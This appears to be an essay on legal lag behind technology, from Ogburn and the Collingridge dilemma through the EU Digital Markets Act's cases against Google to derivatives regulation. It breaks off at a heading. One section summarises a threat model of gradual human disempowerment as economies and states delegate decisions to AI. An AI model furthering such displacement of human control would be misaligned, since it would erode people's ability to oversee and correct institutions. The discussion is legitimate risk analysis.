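# The pacing problem: legal lag and AI-driven changes in social structure

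## The pacing problem, gradual disempowerment and law-following AI

The pacing problem is the claim that technology and its social effects change faster than law and regulation can respond. Lawyers have made this complaint about railways, computers, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the internet, and many now make it about artificial intelligence. The worry is that by the time a legislature has written a rule and an agency or court has enforced it, people may have arranged so much around the new practice that undoing it would be too disruptive.

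AI systems can take over decisions such as whom to hire, which supplier to use or where to invest, whereas earlier machines mostly changed how people carried out their decisions. People may delegate these decisions in steps too small to prompt legislation. Some researchers fear that the steps add up to a lasting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, which they call gradual disempowerment. Whether law could set limits before the delegation becomes too settled to reverse depends in part on how slow law really is, and other fields, from finance to gig work, offer evidence on this.

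### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The idea began in sociology, where William F. Ogburn introduced the phrase "cultural lag" in his book *Social Change* (1922), according to *Sociology and Scientism*. Ogburn distinguished a culture's material side, such as its houses, factories, machines and raw materials, from its "adaptive culture", the customs, beliefs, laws and forms of government through which people adjust to material conditions. When the material side changes, the adaptive side usually changes later, and people live through a period of maladjustment in between.

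Ogburn's main test was the law on industrial accidents in the United States. Before machine industry, accidents were few, and an injured worker could sue an employer for negligence. Factories, mines and railways then multiplied the injuries. Ogburn had no count of early accidents, so he estimated 3,500 deaths in 1870 by applying a later death rate of about one per thousand to the 3.5 million men in industrial work that year. From this and from figures on coal, iron and railway mileage, he concluded that the country had begun to need compensation laws sometime between 1850 and 1870. No state had one in force before 1910, and by January 1922 only six still lacked one. He put the lag at about half a century.

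Statutes give a firm date for the end of that period, but its beginning depends on Ogburn's judgement of when the need arose. A higher threshold of need would give a shorter lag from the same facts. Ogburn also allowed that people might in principle work out an adjustment before the machines arrived, though he thought this would take a very high degree of planning, prediction and control.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why such planning is so hard. A society can still control a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma. *Social Control of Technological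 Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, attributes the later loss of control to the people and institutions that have adapted to the technology and now have an interest in keeping it. This process ends in entrenchment, when so much depends on a practice that lawmakers will not accept the consequences of reversing it.

Collingridge thought some control was still possible. He advised preferring decisions that people can correct later, keeping several technical options open, and managing entrenchment as it grows. For instance, a system of many small units leaves a society more room to change course than a few very large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on innovation policy cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies.

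*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) is an edited book on biotechnology, nanotechnology, robotics and other new fields. In his chapter, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, attributes the gap both to accelerating technology and to gridlocked legislatures, increasingly rigid regulation and slow courts. One of his examples, offered half in jest, is a lawsuit at the European Court of Human Rights to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, on the ground that it might destroy the earth. The court refused an interim order, and a spokesperson said a decision on the merits could take several years.

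According to Marchant, the mismatch between the pace of technology and the pace of law leaves some problems under increasingly obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight. These call for different remedies. A legislature updating an obsolete rule can draw on an existing agency, budget and body of precedent, but it will face opposition from people who have arranged their affairs around that rule. Where no oversight exists, the legislature has to set up the whole system, and until it does, there may be no official responsible for noticing the harm.

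### How new technology unsettles existing law

In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales, argues that a technology matters to law when it lets people do things, make things or form relationships that were not possible before. She sorts the resulting problems into four kinds, and her examples from railways and IVF show that these kinds depend little on the particular technology.

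The first kind of problem is a need for new rules. Railways killed and injured workers and bystanders in new ways, and legislatures passed special safety laws; IVF raised demands for a ban or at least regulation. The second is uncertainty about what existing law means. English judges of the 1830s and 1840s had to decide whether a contract to run track across a neighbour's land created a right in the land, and lawyers later asked whether an embryo in a laboratory was a person, property or something else. In the third kind, the meaning is clear but the rule covers too much or too little. A carrier's ordinary duties included delivery to the customer's premises, which railways could not do, while most jurisdictions had no criminal penalty for "stealing" an embryo. The last kind is obsolescence, where a rule's premise no longer holds. Courts had assumed that a right to cross someone's land was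 personal to its holder unless the holder owned land nearby, which made little sense once the holder was a railway company.

This account narrows the pacing problem. Bennett Moses points out in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that all conduct is subject to law, and that killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly invented device. Most inventions create no need for legal change. When a Massachusetts court had to decide whether a name at the end of an email counted as a signature, it relied on older cases about telegrams. *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (Bennett Moses, 2007) therefore argues that the metaphor of law losing a race to technology overstates the problem. The metaphor also treats law and technology as if each were uniform, when each is a collection of very different things.

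She is also sceptical of "technology-neutral" drafting, a popular remedy in which a statute avoids naming any particular device. Such wording may be fair to existing technologies, but drafters cannot foresee the conduct that later ones will make possible. She puts more trust in the agencies, courts and law reform bodies that keep a statute working after its enactment. She argues that the slowness of legislatures can even be a reason to wait, because a parliament that cannot amend quickly may do badly if it legislates while a technology is still changing.

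Bennett Moses concentrates on technologies whose very existence calls for legal change. She sets aside series of small improvements that individually need no legal response but may together alter the economy or society so much that law has to change. AI produces both kinds of change. A system that imitates a person's voice creates new conduct and fits her four categories well. The categories help less with the cumulative change that results when a thousand firms each let software make a few more decisions.

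### Dating and measuring the lag

Legal lag is the time between the spread of a practice and the first effective enforcement of a rule on it. It has four stages: public authorities recognise the practice as a problem, a legislature or agency enacts a rule, the rule starts to apply, and an authority or court later enforces it for the first time.

A single figure for legal lag does not show whether the years went into noticing the problem, agreeing on a rule, waiting for it to apply or acting on it. Dating each stage separately lets one compare where the delay occurred in platforms, derivatives, high-speed trading and gig work. A measure that stopped at enactment would also count failed laws as successes. In the United States, Maryland passed a limited compensation act for workplace accidents in 1902, Montana followed in 1909 and New York passed a general one in 1910, but courts struck down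 all three as unconstitutional.

A recent proposal divides the delay differently. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, deals with robots and other machines that combine AI with sensing and movement, and distinguishes three lags:

| Lag | What it measures | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Time until deployment and its effects on tasks become reliably visible | How often operators report, how late the reports arrive, what share of deployments standard disclosure covers |
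| Institutional | Time from a verified signal to a substantive response | Delay before a regulatory review, retraining scheme or competition intervention |
| Distributive | Time until help reaches the workers or regions that lose | Delay between measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment and the arrival of support |

The observational lag is the most useful addition, because it covers the period before anyone in government knows there is something to recognise. Liu's example is a warehouse where mobile robots take over internal transport while people still pick, pack and check. Nobody loses a job, so employment statistics barely change even though the work is different. Robot counts do not help much either, because they give the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees (177 worldwide in 2024) but not which tasks the robots took over.

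Liu also defines the institutional lag as ending with a substantive response, meaning one that changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. A formal review is enough to end this lag, but legal lag continues until somebody enforces a rule, so Liu's measure can be several years shorter for the same case. The distributive lag may be longer than either, since a regulator can enforce a rule well before any support reaches a displaced worker.

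Liu suggests automatic triggers to turn observation into action. In the warehouse, a review might start when robot operating hours rise by more than 20 per cent in a year while human hours in the same tasks fall by more than 10 per cent, or when one platform controls over half of the automated workflow capacity in a regional market. These numbers are illustrations that Liu has not validated. Liu has also not measured the three lags in any sector, and data on the deployment of robots that run on general AI models remain thin. Liu points out that a fast response on one indicator can also mislead, because a government may react quickly to the deployments it can see while most go unreported.

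### Does law only follow?

All of these accounts assume that technology changes first and law responds. The abstract of the University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26* describes this as the widely accepted view, on which law is "a follower, not a leader". Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, gives law a larger role in *Law, Science, and Technology*. She has long argued that law shapes what people accept as proof, what an inventor can own and which risks count as tolerable. Patent law and the law on liability for injuries set the conditions under which firms develop a technology at all. If she is right, some of what looks like a race between technology and law is technology developing in directions set by earlier law.

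Ogburn's own evidence can be read this way. Judges had only recently invented the defences that made it so hard for injured workers to recover damages, in England from 1837 and in the United States from 1841. Courts held that a worker accepted the ordinary risks of the job, and that he could not recover if his own carelessness had contributed to the accident or if a fellow worker had caused it. These rules appeared near the beginning of industrialisation and kept employers from bearing the cost of accidents while industry grew. On this evidence, the law of industrial accidents responded early, in favour of employers, and protection for workers came half a century late. Fairfield's *Runaway Technology* goes further, arguing that law can keep up with technology and is often far ahead of it.

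The idea that law lags behind technology also has political uses. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how Ogburn's concept was received, critics attacked the concept as subjective, and it survived partly because it let social scientists take sides on social issues while looking impartial. Calling a law "behind" implies a judgment about where it ought to be. The pacing problem can likewise support different political programmes. Marchant and his co-editors use it to argue for more timely oversight. A blog post, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), welcomes it as "the great equalizer" in debates over governing technology, because it forces governments to rethink how they regulate many sectors. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) rejects the call for new law altogether, arguing that early technology statutes do harm and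 that the general rules of the common law suffice.

These objections count against the general claim that law lags, which is too vague to test, but much less against a claim about one practice with specific dates. People who disagree about whether a rule was wise can still agree on when it took effect and when the first fine was issued. The start of the lag remains a matter of judgement, so measuring it honestly requires explaining the choice of starting date and considering whether earlier law had helped the practice spread.

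### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route to AI catastrophe that requires neither deliberate misuse nor a sudden bid for power by a system whose goals differ from its makers'. Most accounts of catastrophic risk from AI involve one or the other.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Firms need workers and pay them wages, which the workers spend on what they want. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives even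 autocrats some reason to educate people and keep their consent. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintentional influence is easier to overlook, since nobody has ever seen a society without it.

AI could remove institutions' dependence on human labour. Looms and calculators each replaced a narrow task, and people could move to others, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people across nearly all cognitive work. A firm that insists on close human oversight of its investments and supply chain would then lose ground to a rival that delegates these decisions to AI. Workers and employers who expect automation would stop investing in skills, which would make automation more necessary. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. These changes would also reinforce one another, since companies that profit from replacing people could spend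 some of that money on influencing policy and public opinion in favour of further replacement.

In "relative disempowerment", the milder outcome, people may be richer than before but have less and less say over where the economy goes. In "absolute disempowerment", the severe one, they struggle to obtain land, energy and other necessities in competition with AI systems. "Gradual Disempowerment" describes the loss as effectively irreversible and states that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

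Each step in this chain can be lawful. A company may buy software instead of hiring, a manager may follow the software's recommendations, an investor may prefer firms with fewer employees, and all of them may lobby. Courts and regulators ordinarily act on specific wrongs by specific people, but here the harm comes from the steps combined. Some steps will break a rule, as when a hiring system discriminates, and a court can stop that system. The employer may then replace it with one that does not discriminate, and people will have no more influence over hiring than they had under the first system.

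Existing law may even encourage delegation to AI. Employers must pay human workers at least the minimum wage, meet safety standards and make social security contributions, and Kulveit and colleagues contrast these burdens with a "regulatory vacuum" around AI. "Vacuum" is an overstatement, since Liu lists binding laws and technical standards that already apply to AI systems and robots or soon will, and general law also covers what people do with AI. The difference in cost between a worker and a machine can still persist, because product-safety duties do not impose an equivalent of payroll contributions.

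"Gradual Disempowerment" reasons from incentives and does not claim that the outcome has been observed. Its argument depends heavily on AI becoming a superior substitute for people in almost every kind of cognitive work. Labour's share of American income held steady through a century of earlier inventions, and if people again find work that machines do not do better, they will keep the leverage that the paper predicts they will lose. Voters might also act in time, but that depends on how far the law lags behind AI.

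Gradual disempowerment would be a hard version of the Collingridge dilemma. In the early years, the economy would grow strongly and the usual statistics would look healthy, so opponents would have little harm to point to. Later, the process would be harder to control than an ordinary entrenched industry, because it would have weakened the means of control: workers' bargaining power, the state's dependence on its citizens, and perhaps the independence of the legislature that would have to write the rule. Half a century passed before American states compensated injured workers, but industry still needed workers throughout that time, so they kept some bargaining power.

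### Law-following AI

Developers can build restraint into AI systems, adding to the restraint that legislatures and courts provide. A law-following AI is an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering questions) designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal means while otherwise pursuing the goals set by its principal, the person or body it acts for. If a company tells such an agent to cut purchasing costs, the agent bargains hard and changes suppliers, but it will not bribe an official or forge an invoice, even if told to.

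That design guards against crimes committed by AI, but only against conduct that the law in force prohibits. A law-following agent would help a company at every step of lawfully handing its hiring, lending or investment decisions to AI. The first question is therefore whether legislatures, agencies and courts can bring limits on such delegation into force before it becomes entrenched. The second is what a law-following AI should do until then, when a rule may exist only as a bill or as a statute that will not apply for another two years.

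## Digital platforms and the EU Digital Markets Act

Between 2010 and 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive and competition authority, pursued Google twice for much the same conduct. It first used general competition law, then the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a statute written for the largest online platforms. Because the facts of the two attempts overlap so heavily, comparing them gives a fair idea of how much of the delay came from the kind of law the Commission had to use.

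### Why platform markets tip

A market tips when one firm's lead keeps attracting more customers, even when a rival's product is as good. Network effects are one cause. A messaging service becomes more useful to each user as more of that user's contacts join. Suppose an app is worth one euro a month to a user for every ten contacts on it. If the user has 50 contacts on one app and 10 on another, the smaller app must be worth four euros a month more in other ways before the user will switch. If the ten contacts on the smaller app move to the larger one, the gap grows to six euros, although neither app has changed.

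Search engines also improve with use. Queries and clicks help show which pages answer which questions, so the most popular engine has the most data for improving its rankings, and better rankings attract more users. Defaults also protect the leader, because most people keep the browser or search engine that came with their phone. The firm that controls the operating system chooses the default, and other firms can pay it to choose theirs. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which sets out the evidence for the first review of the DMA, lists network effects, economies of scale and data advantages among the reasons why enforcement after the event alone could not deal with these markets.

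Delay therefore does more harm here than in most areas of law. A ban on a dangerous toy still works if a court takes ten years to impose it. In a tipping market, the leading firm gains users, data and default positions during those ten years while some of its rivals close, so an order that would have restored competition at the start may have little effect by the end. Collingridge described this kind of entrenchment. It is not inevitable, since people can use two messaging apps or compare two search engines, and some firms told the Commission that cloud computing shows no tendency to tip.

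### The Google Shopping case

In February 2010, the price-comparison sites Foundem and Ciao (owned by Microsoft) and the legal search engine eJustice complained to the European Commission that Google placed links to its own services above theirs (Boulton, *Google Faces EU Antitrust Investigation over Search*, 2010). The Commission opened formal proceedings on 30 November, cautioning that this did not mean it had proof of any infringement (European Commission, *Antitrust*, 2010).

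The Commission took until 27 June 2017 to find that proof. It spent part of that time trying to settle, but gave up after complainants objected to three successive offers from Google. It then had to define the relevant markets in 13 countries, show that Google was dominant in them, establish what Google had done and show that this could harm competition. It found that Google displayed its own shopping results in boxes at the top of the page, with pictures and text, while rival comparison sites appeared as plain blue links that Google's ranking algorithms could push down the page. It fined Google about €2.42 billion.

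Google appealed twice, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024) summarises both rulings. In November 2021 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld the fine but annulled part of the decision because the Commission had not proved even a potential effect on competition in general search. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 10 September 2024, almost 14 years after the case began.

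The Court of Justice also explained that a dominant firm does not, as a general rule, break competition law by favouring its own products. Google had broken it because of the features of this market and the circumstances of this case. A similar complaint from a hotel-booking site would therefore need a separate investigation, with its own evidence of effects. A Google spokesperson likewise told Euronews (2024) that the judgment concerned "a very specific set of facts".

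The appeals did not delay the remedy, because an appeal to the Court of Justice does not normally suspend the contested decision. Google changed its shopping results in 2017 and says the change has brought billions of clicks to more than 800 comparison services. But in March 2025 the Commission preliminarily found, this time under the DMA, that Google was still favouring its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results over those of rivals.

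### Duties set in advance

The Commission proposed the DMA in December 2020. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 14 September 2022, and it entered into force that November. The DMA began to apply in May 2023, and that September the Commission designated the first six "gatekeepers", the firms that have to obey it. They had six months to comply, so the main duties became binding in March 2024.

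The Digital Markets Act replaces most of the economic argument of a competition case with two size tests, and a firm that meets both counts as a gatekeeper. First, its EU turnover must have reached €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or its market value must have averaged €75 billion in the last one. Second, it must run a "core platform service", such as a search engine, app store or social network, that had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of those three years. A firm that meets both tests can still argue that its service is not an important gateway between businesses and customers. Of 15 such rebuttals, the Commission accepted seven outright, rejected three and examined the other five further. By April 2026 it had designated seven companies for 23 services: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance,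 Meta and Microsoft.

Once designated, a firm must follow a fixed list of duties whether or not anyone can show that breaking them did harm. The change resembles the difference between prosecuting someone for dangerous driving and fining them for speeding. Three of the duties correspond closely to the causes of tipping:

- *Ranking.* A gatekeeper may not rank its own services above similar services from others. This is the conduct in Google Shopping, now prohibited for every kind of service and without any proof of effects.
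- *Defaults.* Users must be able to remove non-essential apps and change default settings easily. On phones, they must see a choice screen, a list of alternative browsers or search engines from which to pick.
- *Search data.* A gatekeeper that runs a search engine must give rival engines access to anonymised data on queries, clicks and rankings, on fair terms. Google is the only firm this covers.

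Another duty requires gatekeepers to let businesses tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, a practice known as steering. Before March 2024, app developers could not do this inside apps they distributed through Apple's or Google's store.

Most enforcement happens in discussions between the Commission and the gatekeepers. If those fail, the Commission can issue a specification decision, which sets out exactly how a firm must comply, or fine the firm up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. It issued the first fines on 23 April 2025, fining Apple €500 million for restricting app developers from directing users to offers outside the App Store, and Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users either pay or agree to have their personal data combined. Both companies appealed.

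On 23 July 2026, the European Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search and €430 million for restricting steering on Google Play (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Google had 60 days to comply or face periodic penalties, according to PPC Land's *EU fines Google 890 million euros* (2026). The investigation took 28 months, compared with 79 months for the Google Shopping case, which concerned closely related conduct. The shorter time must partly reflect what the Commission had learned about Google's search pages in the earlier case.

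Appeals against gatekeeper designations remain slow. The General Court upheld Apple's designation for its App Store and iPhone operating system on 8 July 2026, nearly three years after the Commission made it, as Xinhua reported in *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, lost its challenge in the General Court in 2024, and its appeal is the first DMA case to reach the Court of Justice. According to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*, an adviser to the court recommended in October 2026 that the court reject the appeal. Gatekeepers have had to comply while they litigate, so these appeals have prolonged legal uncertainty more than they have delayed compliance.

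### Effects, costs and objections

Browser makers report the clearest gains. After Apple and Google introduced choice screens, the small browser company Aloha reported a 250 per cent increase in new users, and Mozilla said that daily users of Firefox on iPhones had doubled in Germany and France. These are the companies' own figures and describe growth from a small base. Many users have also refused to let gatekeepers combine their data. European Commission staff report that more than 45 per cent of users withhold consent for some gatekeepers, and that the share reaches 90 per cent on some consent screens, but they note that a screen's design strongly affects the answer.

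Other duties have had less effect. Two start-ups, BirdyChat and Haiket, launched messaging services in November 2025 that can exchange messages with WhatsApp. Rival app stores now operate on iPhones, where Apple's used to be the only one, but there are few public data on how many people use them. Google offered to license its search data, but almost no one accepted. Rival search engines objected that the data covered too little, that Google's method of anonymising them removed much of their value, and that the price and conditions were unfair. None of these changes amounts to a shift in market share. In search, where the Commission's efforts began, the web-analytics firm StatCounter still estimated Google's share in Europe at about 90 per cent in 2025.

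Some businesses say the ranking duty has harmed them. Google removed some links to its own services and gave comparison and booking sites more space. Associations of hotels, airlines and retailers complain that this pushed their members' own websites down the page. One association reported that some retailers had lost 40 to 50 per cent of their unpaid search traffic, and small hospitality firms reported falls of 20 to 30 per cent in web traffic or direct sales. Some of the sites that gained are gatekeepers themselves. These claims come from interested parties, but they are plausible because space at the top of a results page is limited.

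Gatekeepers object to the cost of compliance, to vague duties and to the security risks of opening their systems, and some want the Act abolished. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the July 2026 decision against Google "product degradation" (Shopifreaks, *EU fines Google €890M for favoring its own services in search results*, 2026). The United States government also objects. McNeil reported that the Commission went ahead with the decision while President Trump was threatening retaliation (*EU strikes Google with $1 billion fine in major crackdown*, 2026).

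Delayed features are the objection to the DMA that affects consumers most directly. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its AI features, Apple Intelligence, from iPhones in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty under the DMA. They reached the EU in spring 2025, about five months after their American launch. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the announcement as an admission that Apple expected the features to disadvantage rivals. Both explanations could be right. The access rules may have complicated the launch, and Apple also had a reason to make European customers blame the law.

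The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026), the official review of the Act, replies that lawmakers took the costs into account, that these costs fall on a handful of very large firms, and that they should decline as firms build compliance into new products. It adds that case-by-case enforcement would have cost everyone more and taken much longer, if it could have achieved the same results at all. The Commission is judging its own law, but the dates of the two Google cases support its claim about speed. They don't support its claim about cost, because nobody has estimated how expensive case-by-case enforcement would have been.

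Many smaller firms told the Commission that it enforces the Act too slowly and that gatekeepers comply only in form, designing screens and fees that discourage people from leaving. The Commission's record gives them some support. In April 2025 it told Apple that Apple's terms for rival app stores appeared to break the Act, and a year later the investigation was still open.

### AI assistants and cloud computing

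The DMA entered into force on 1 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Legislators had settled the list of core platform services before ChatGPT made chatbots popular. The list includes search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants, but has no category for chatbots or AI models.

AI can fall under the Act in several ways. If a gatekeeper builds AI into a designated service, as Google has with the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, the Act's existing duties apply to that feature. The maker of a designated operating system has to give rival AI assistants access to the phone functions they need. The Commission could also decide that a chatbot is a virtual assistant and designate it, though by April 2026 no firm had notified an assistant that met the thresholds.

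Those thresholds are slow to capture a fast-growing service because a firm must meet them for three consecutive years. The rule exists to exclude companies whose success may not last, but it also means that a chatbot whose European audience first passed 45 million in 2024 would not meet the test until the end of 2026. After an investigation, the Commission can designate a firm that misses the thresholds, and it can impose a lighter set of duties on one that is not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be. This second power, which the Commission has never used, directly addresses the Collingridge dilemma by allowing light control before the evidence of harm is complete.

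In the Commission's 2025 consultation on AI, many respondents wanted firm enforcement of the existing duties, a large number wanted new ones (such as a category for generative AI), and a smaller group, including the gatekeepers, argued that competition in AI was strong and that intervention would be premature. The review concluded in April 2026 that the Act did not need amending. Kirkwood (2026), in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, read this as a choice to enforce the Act without changing its scope, although many respondents had asked for more.

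The Commission acted within that scope on 16 July 2026 with two sets of binding measures, announced in the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). One set opens Android to rival AI services. At the time, competing assistants faced barriers to responding to a spoken trigger and acting in other apps, while Google's own assistant, Gemini, was deeply integrated. The other set specifies what search data Google must share and how to anonymise and price them, and it extends access to AI services that include web search. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that Google has appealed against both and asked the General Court for interim relief. Control over an assistant's ability to act in other apps affects which company's system people will use when they delegate a booking or a purchase to AI.

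The Commission acted just as quickly under competition law after Meta changed its terms so that rival AI assistants could no longer reach users through WhatsApp. It opened an investigation in December 2025 and on 9 June 2026 ordered Meta to restore access pending a final decision, according to Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026). Italy's competition authority had already imposed its own interim measures in December 2025. An interim order requires only urgency and a case that appears sound at first sight, so it avoids much of the proof that slowed Google Shopping. The Commission still has to complete the full case.

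General competition law is also becoming more like the DMA. The Commission's September 2026 guidelines on abuse of a dominant position treat favouring one's own products as an abuse in its own right and allow the Commission to presume harm from some kinds of conduct. Skadden's *New EU Dominance Guidelines Target Rebates, Self-Preferencing And Digital Platforms* (2026) criticises this as a retreat from economic analysis towards formalism and predicts court challenges.

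The DMA has covered cloud computing from the start, but none of the big providers met its numerical tests for designation as a gatekeeper. The tests count monthly users and business customers, which suits social networks better than services that companies rent to run their systems. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure anyway. In June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that it should, as The News International reported in *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Many independent AI companies train and run their models on these services, so designation would give them some protection against lock-in, starting six months after a final decision.

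### The American search case

The United States has no equivalent of the DMA. Its Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google under antitrust law in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search. His reasoning centred on Google's contracts to be the default search engine. Google paid Apple and others more than $26 billion under these contracts in 2021, and about half of all American searches went through the access points they covered.

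The market had changed by the time Mehta chose remedies. AI chatbots had barely figured as competitors to search engines at the 2023 trial, but they were the main subject of the 2025 remedies hearing. In his September 2025 decision, Mehta acknowledged that generative AI had changed the course of the case. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and let it keep paying for default placement, partly because he thought AI companies were already better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades. AI also led him to widen the order. He banned exclusive contracts for the Gemini app as well as for search, so that Google could not repeat its search strategy with Gemini, and he required Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI firms. Google appealed in January 2026.

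The comparison with the American lawsuit against Google only partly favours the DMA. The lawsuit was filed and the Act proposed within two months of each other in late 2020. A court ordered Google to share search data after almost five years, and the Commission specified a comparable duty after five and a half. Both decisions have been appealed. The Act reaches further, binding seven companies on many practices, but the American judge could fit his order to the market as it stood in 2025.

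The case also suggests that delay does not always strengthen the leading firm. Delay gave a new technology time to challenge Google, which may do more for competition than an earlier order would have. But Google also used those years to attach its own AI products to the search engine, browser and operating system it already controlled.

### Regulatory debt

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) borrow Ward Cunningham's idea of technical debt, the shortcuts that let a team ship software on time but make every later change harder. Regulatory debt, in their account, builds up when a government relies on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing laws suited to a new technology. The United States never dealt with the market concentration, opacity and surveillance of the big platforms, and AI now depends on those same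 markets. Developers train models on data from the web, social media and data brokers, using a few firms' cloud services, and people reach the models through search engines, browsers, app stores and voice assistants. Rules for a few frontier AI companies would leave these markets unchanged.

Ramzanali and Lenhart give recent examples of shortcuts. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict sales abroad, to make the AI company Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The restriction ended within weeks, after informal negotiation. They are equally doubtful about proposals for an industry body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. They argue that FINRA works only because nearly a century of federal securities law and a public agency support it. They want Congress to create a single expert agency responsible for safety testing, transparency,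 competition and data protection.

The EU already has a law for these markets, the Digital Markets Act, so the argument can be partially tested. Under the Act, the Commission took less than six months from opening proceedings to ordering access to Android for rival AI services, and it did not have to prove harm first. This supports Ramzanali and Lenhart, because a duty enacted for app developers and device makers was already in place when AI companies needed it. The WhatsApp order took about as long, under a treaty article that dates from 1957. Old law is therefore not always a debt, as the Massachusetts court showed when it used telegram cases to decide a question about email. Relying on old law does the most harm where the required proof takes longer to assemble than the market takes to tip.

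### The four dates

The lag starts in January 2008, when Google, as the Commission later found, began favouring its shopping service in Germany and the United Kingdom. The later stages for the DMA are as follows.

| Stage | Date | Event | Time since previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 30 November 2010 | The Commission opens its Google search case | 2 years 11 months |
| Enactment | 14 September 2022 | Parliament and Council adopt the DMA | 11 years 9 months |
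| Application | 7 March 2024 | The duties bind the first gatekeepers | 1 year 6 months |
| First enforcement | 23 April 2025 | The Commission fines Apple and Meta | 1 year 1 month |

By this count, the legal lag is a little over 17 years. For Google's search rankings it is 18 and a half years, because the DMA fine came only in July 2026. If the 2017 competition decision counts as effective enforcement, that lag falls to nine and a half years. Ten years of the delay passed between the opening of the Google case and the proposal for a new law, while the Commission tested what existing law could do. The first fines came four years and four months after the proposal.

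## Over-the-counter derivatives before and after the 2008 crisis

Congress delayed the regulation of privately traded derivatives in the United States, unlike in the Google case, where rivals waited years while the European Commission tested what competition law could do. In 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission asked whether its rules still suited the derivatives market, and Congress responded by suspending the agency's power to change them. In 2000 Congress removed most of that power. It restored the power in 2010, two years after contracts from this market nearly bankrupted AIG, one of the world's largest insurers.

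### What a swap is and why firms traded it privately

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or a share price. In an interest-rate swap, two parties exchange payments based on interest rates. Suppose a company owes $100 million at a variable rate and fears that rates will rise. It agrees to pay a bank 6 per cent of $100 million a year and to receive the market rate on the same sum. If the market rate rises to 8 per cent, the company pays its lenders $8 million but collects a net $2 million from the bank. If the rate falls to 4 per cent, it pays its lenders $4 million and the bank $2 million, so its total cost is $6 million in both cases.

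The $100 million in this example is the notional amount, which is used to calculate payments but never changes hands. Notional amounts therefore greatly overstate what the parties stand to lose. In 1997 a government audit put the market value of these contracts at about 3 per cent of their notional amount.

Brooksley Born gave Congress a similar example (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998) and pointed out that the company could get the same protection from futures, which are standard contracts traded on an exchange. An exchange publishes its prices, and its clearing house stands between buyer and seller and bears the loss if either defaults. A private, or "over-the-counter", swap lacks these safeguards, but the company can match the swap's amount and dates to its own debt.

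The law gave firms another reason to trade privately. American law generally required futures to trade on exchanges supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and it was unclear whether swaps counted as futures. In January 1993 the CFTC exempted swaps between large institutions from most of its rules, provided that the terms were not standardised, each party's creditworthiness mattered and the contracts were not traded on an exchange-like system. Swaps that went through a clearing house did not qualify, so a bank that wanted the exemption had to avoid the systems that would have made its swaps safer and more transparent.

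Private swaps can link firms that know nothing about each other. Suppose a bank sells a swap to a company and offsets the risk by buying a matching swap from a second bank. The second bank then offsets its own risk with a swap from a hedge fund, a lightly regulated fund for wealthy investors. Both banks seem to carry almost no risk. But if the hedge fund fails, the second bank loses its protection and may be unable to pay the first, which had no reason to look into the hedge fund. Because no regulator collected a full list of contracts, nobody could add up what the hedge fund owed to everyone else.

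### The 1998 concept release

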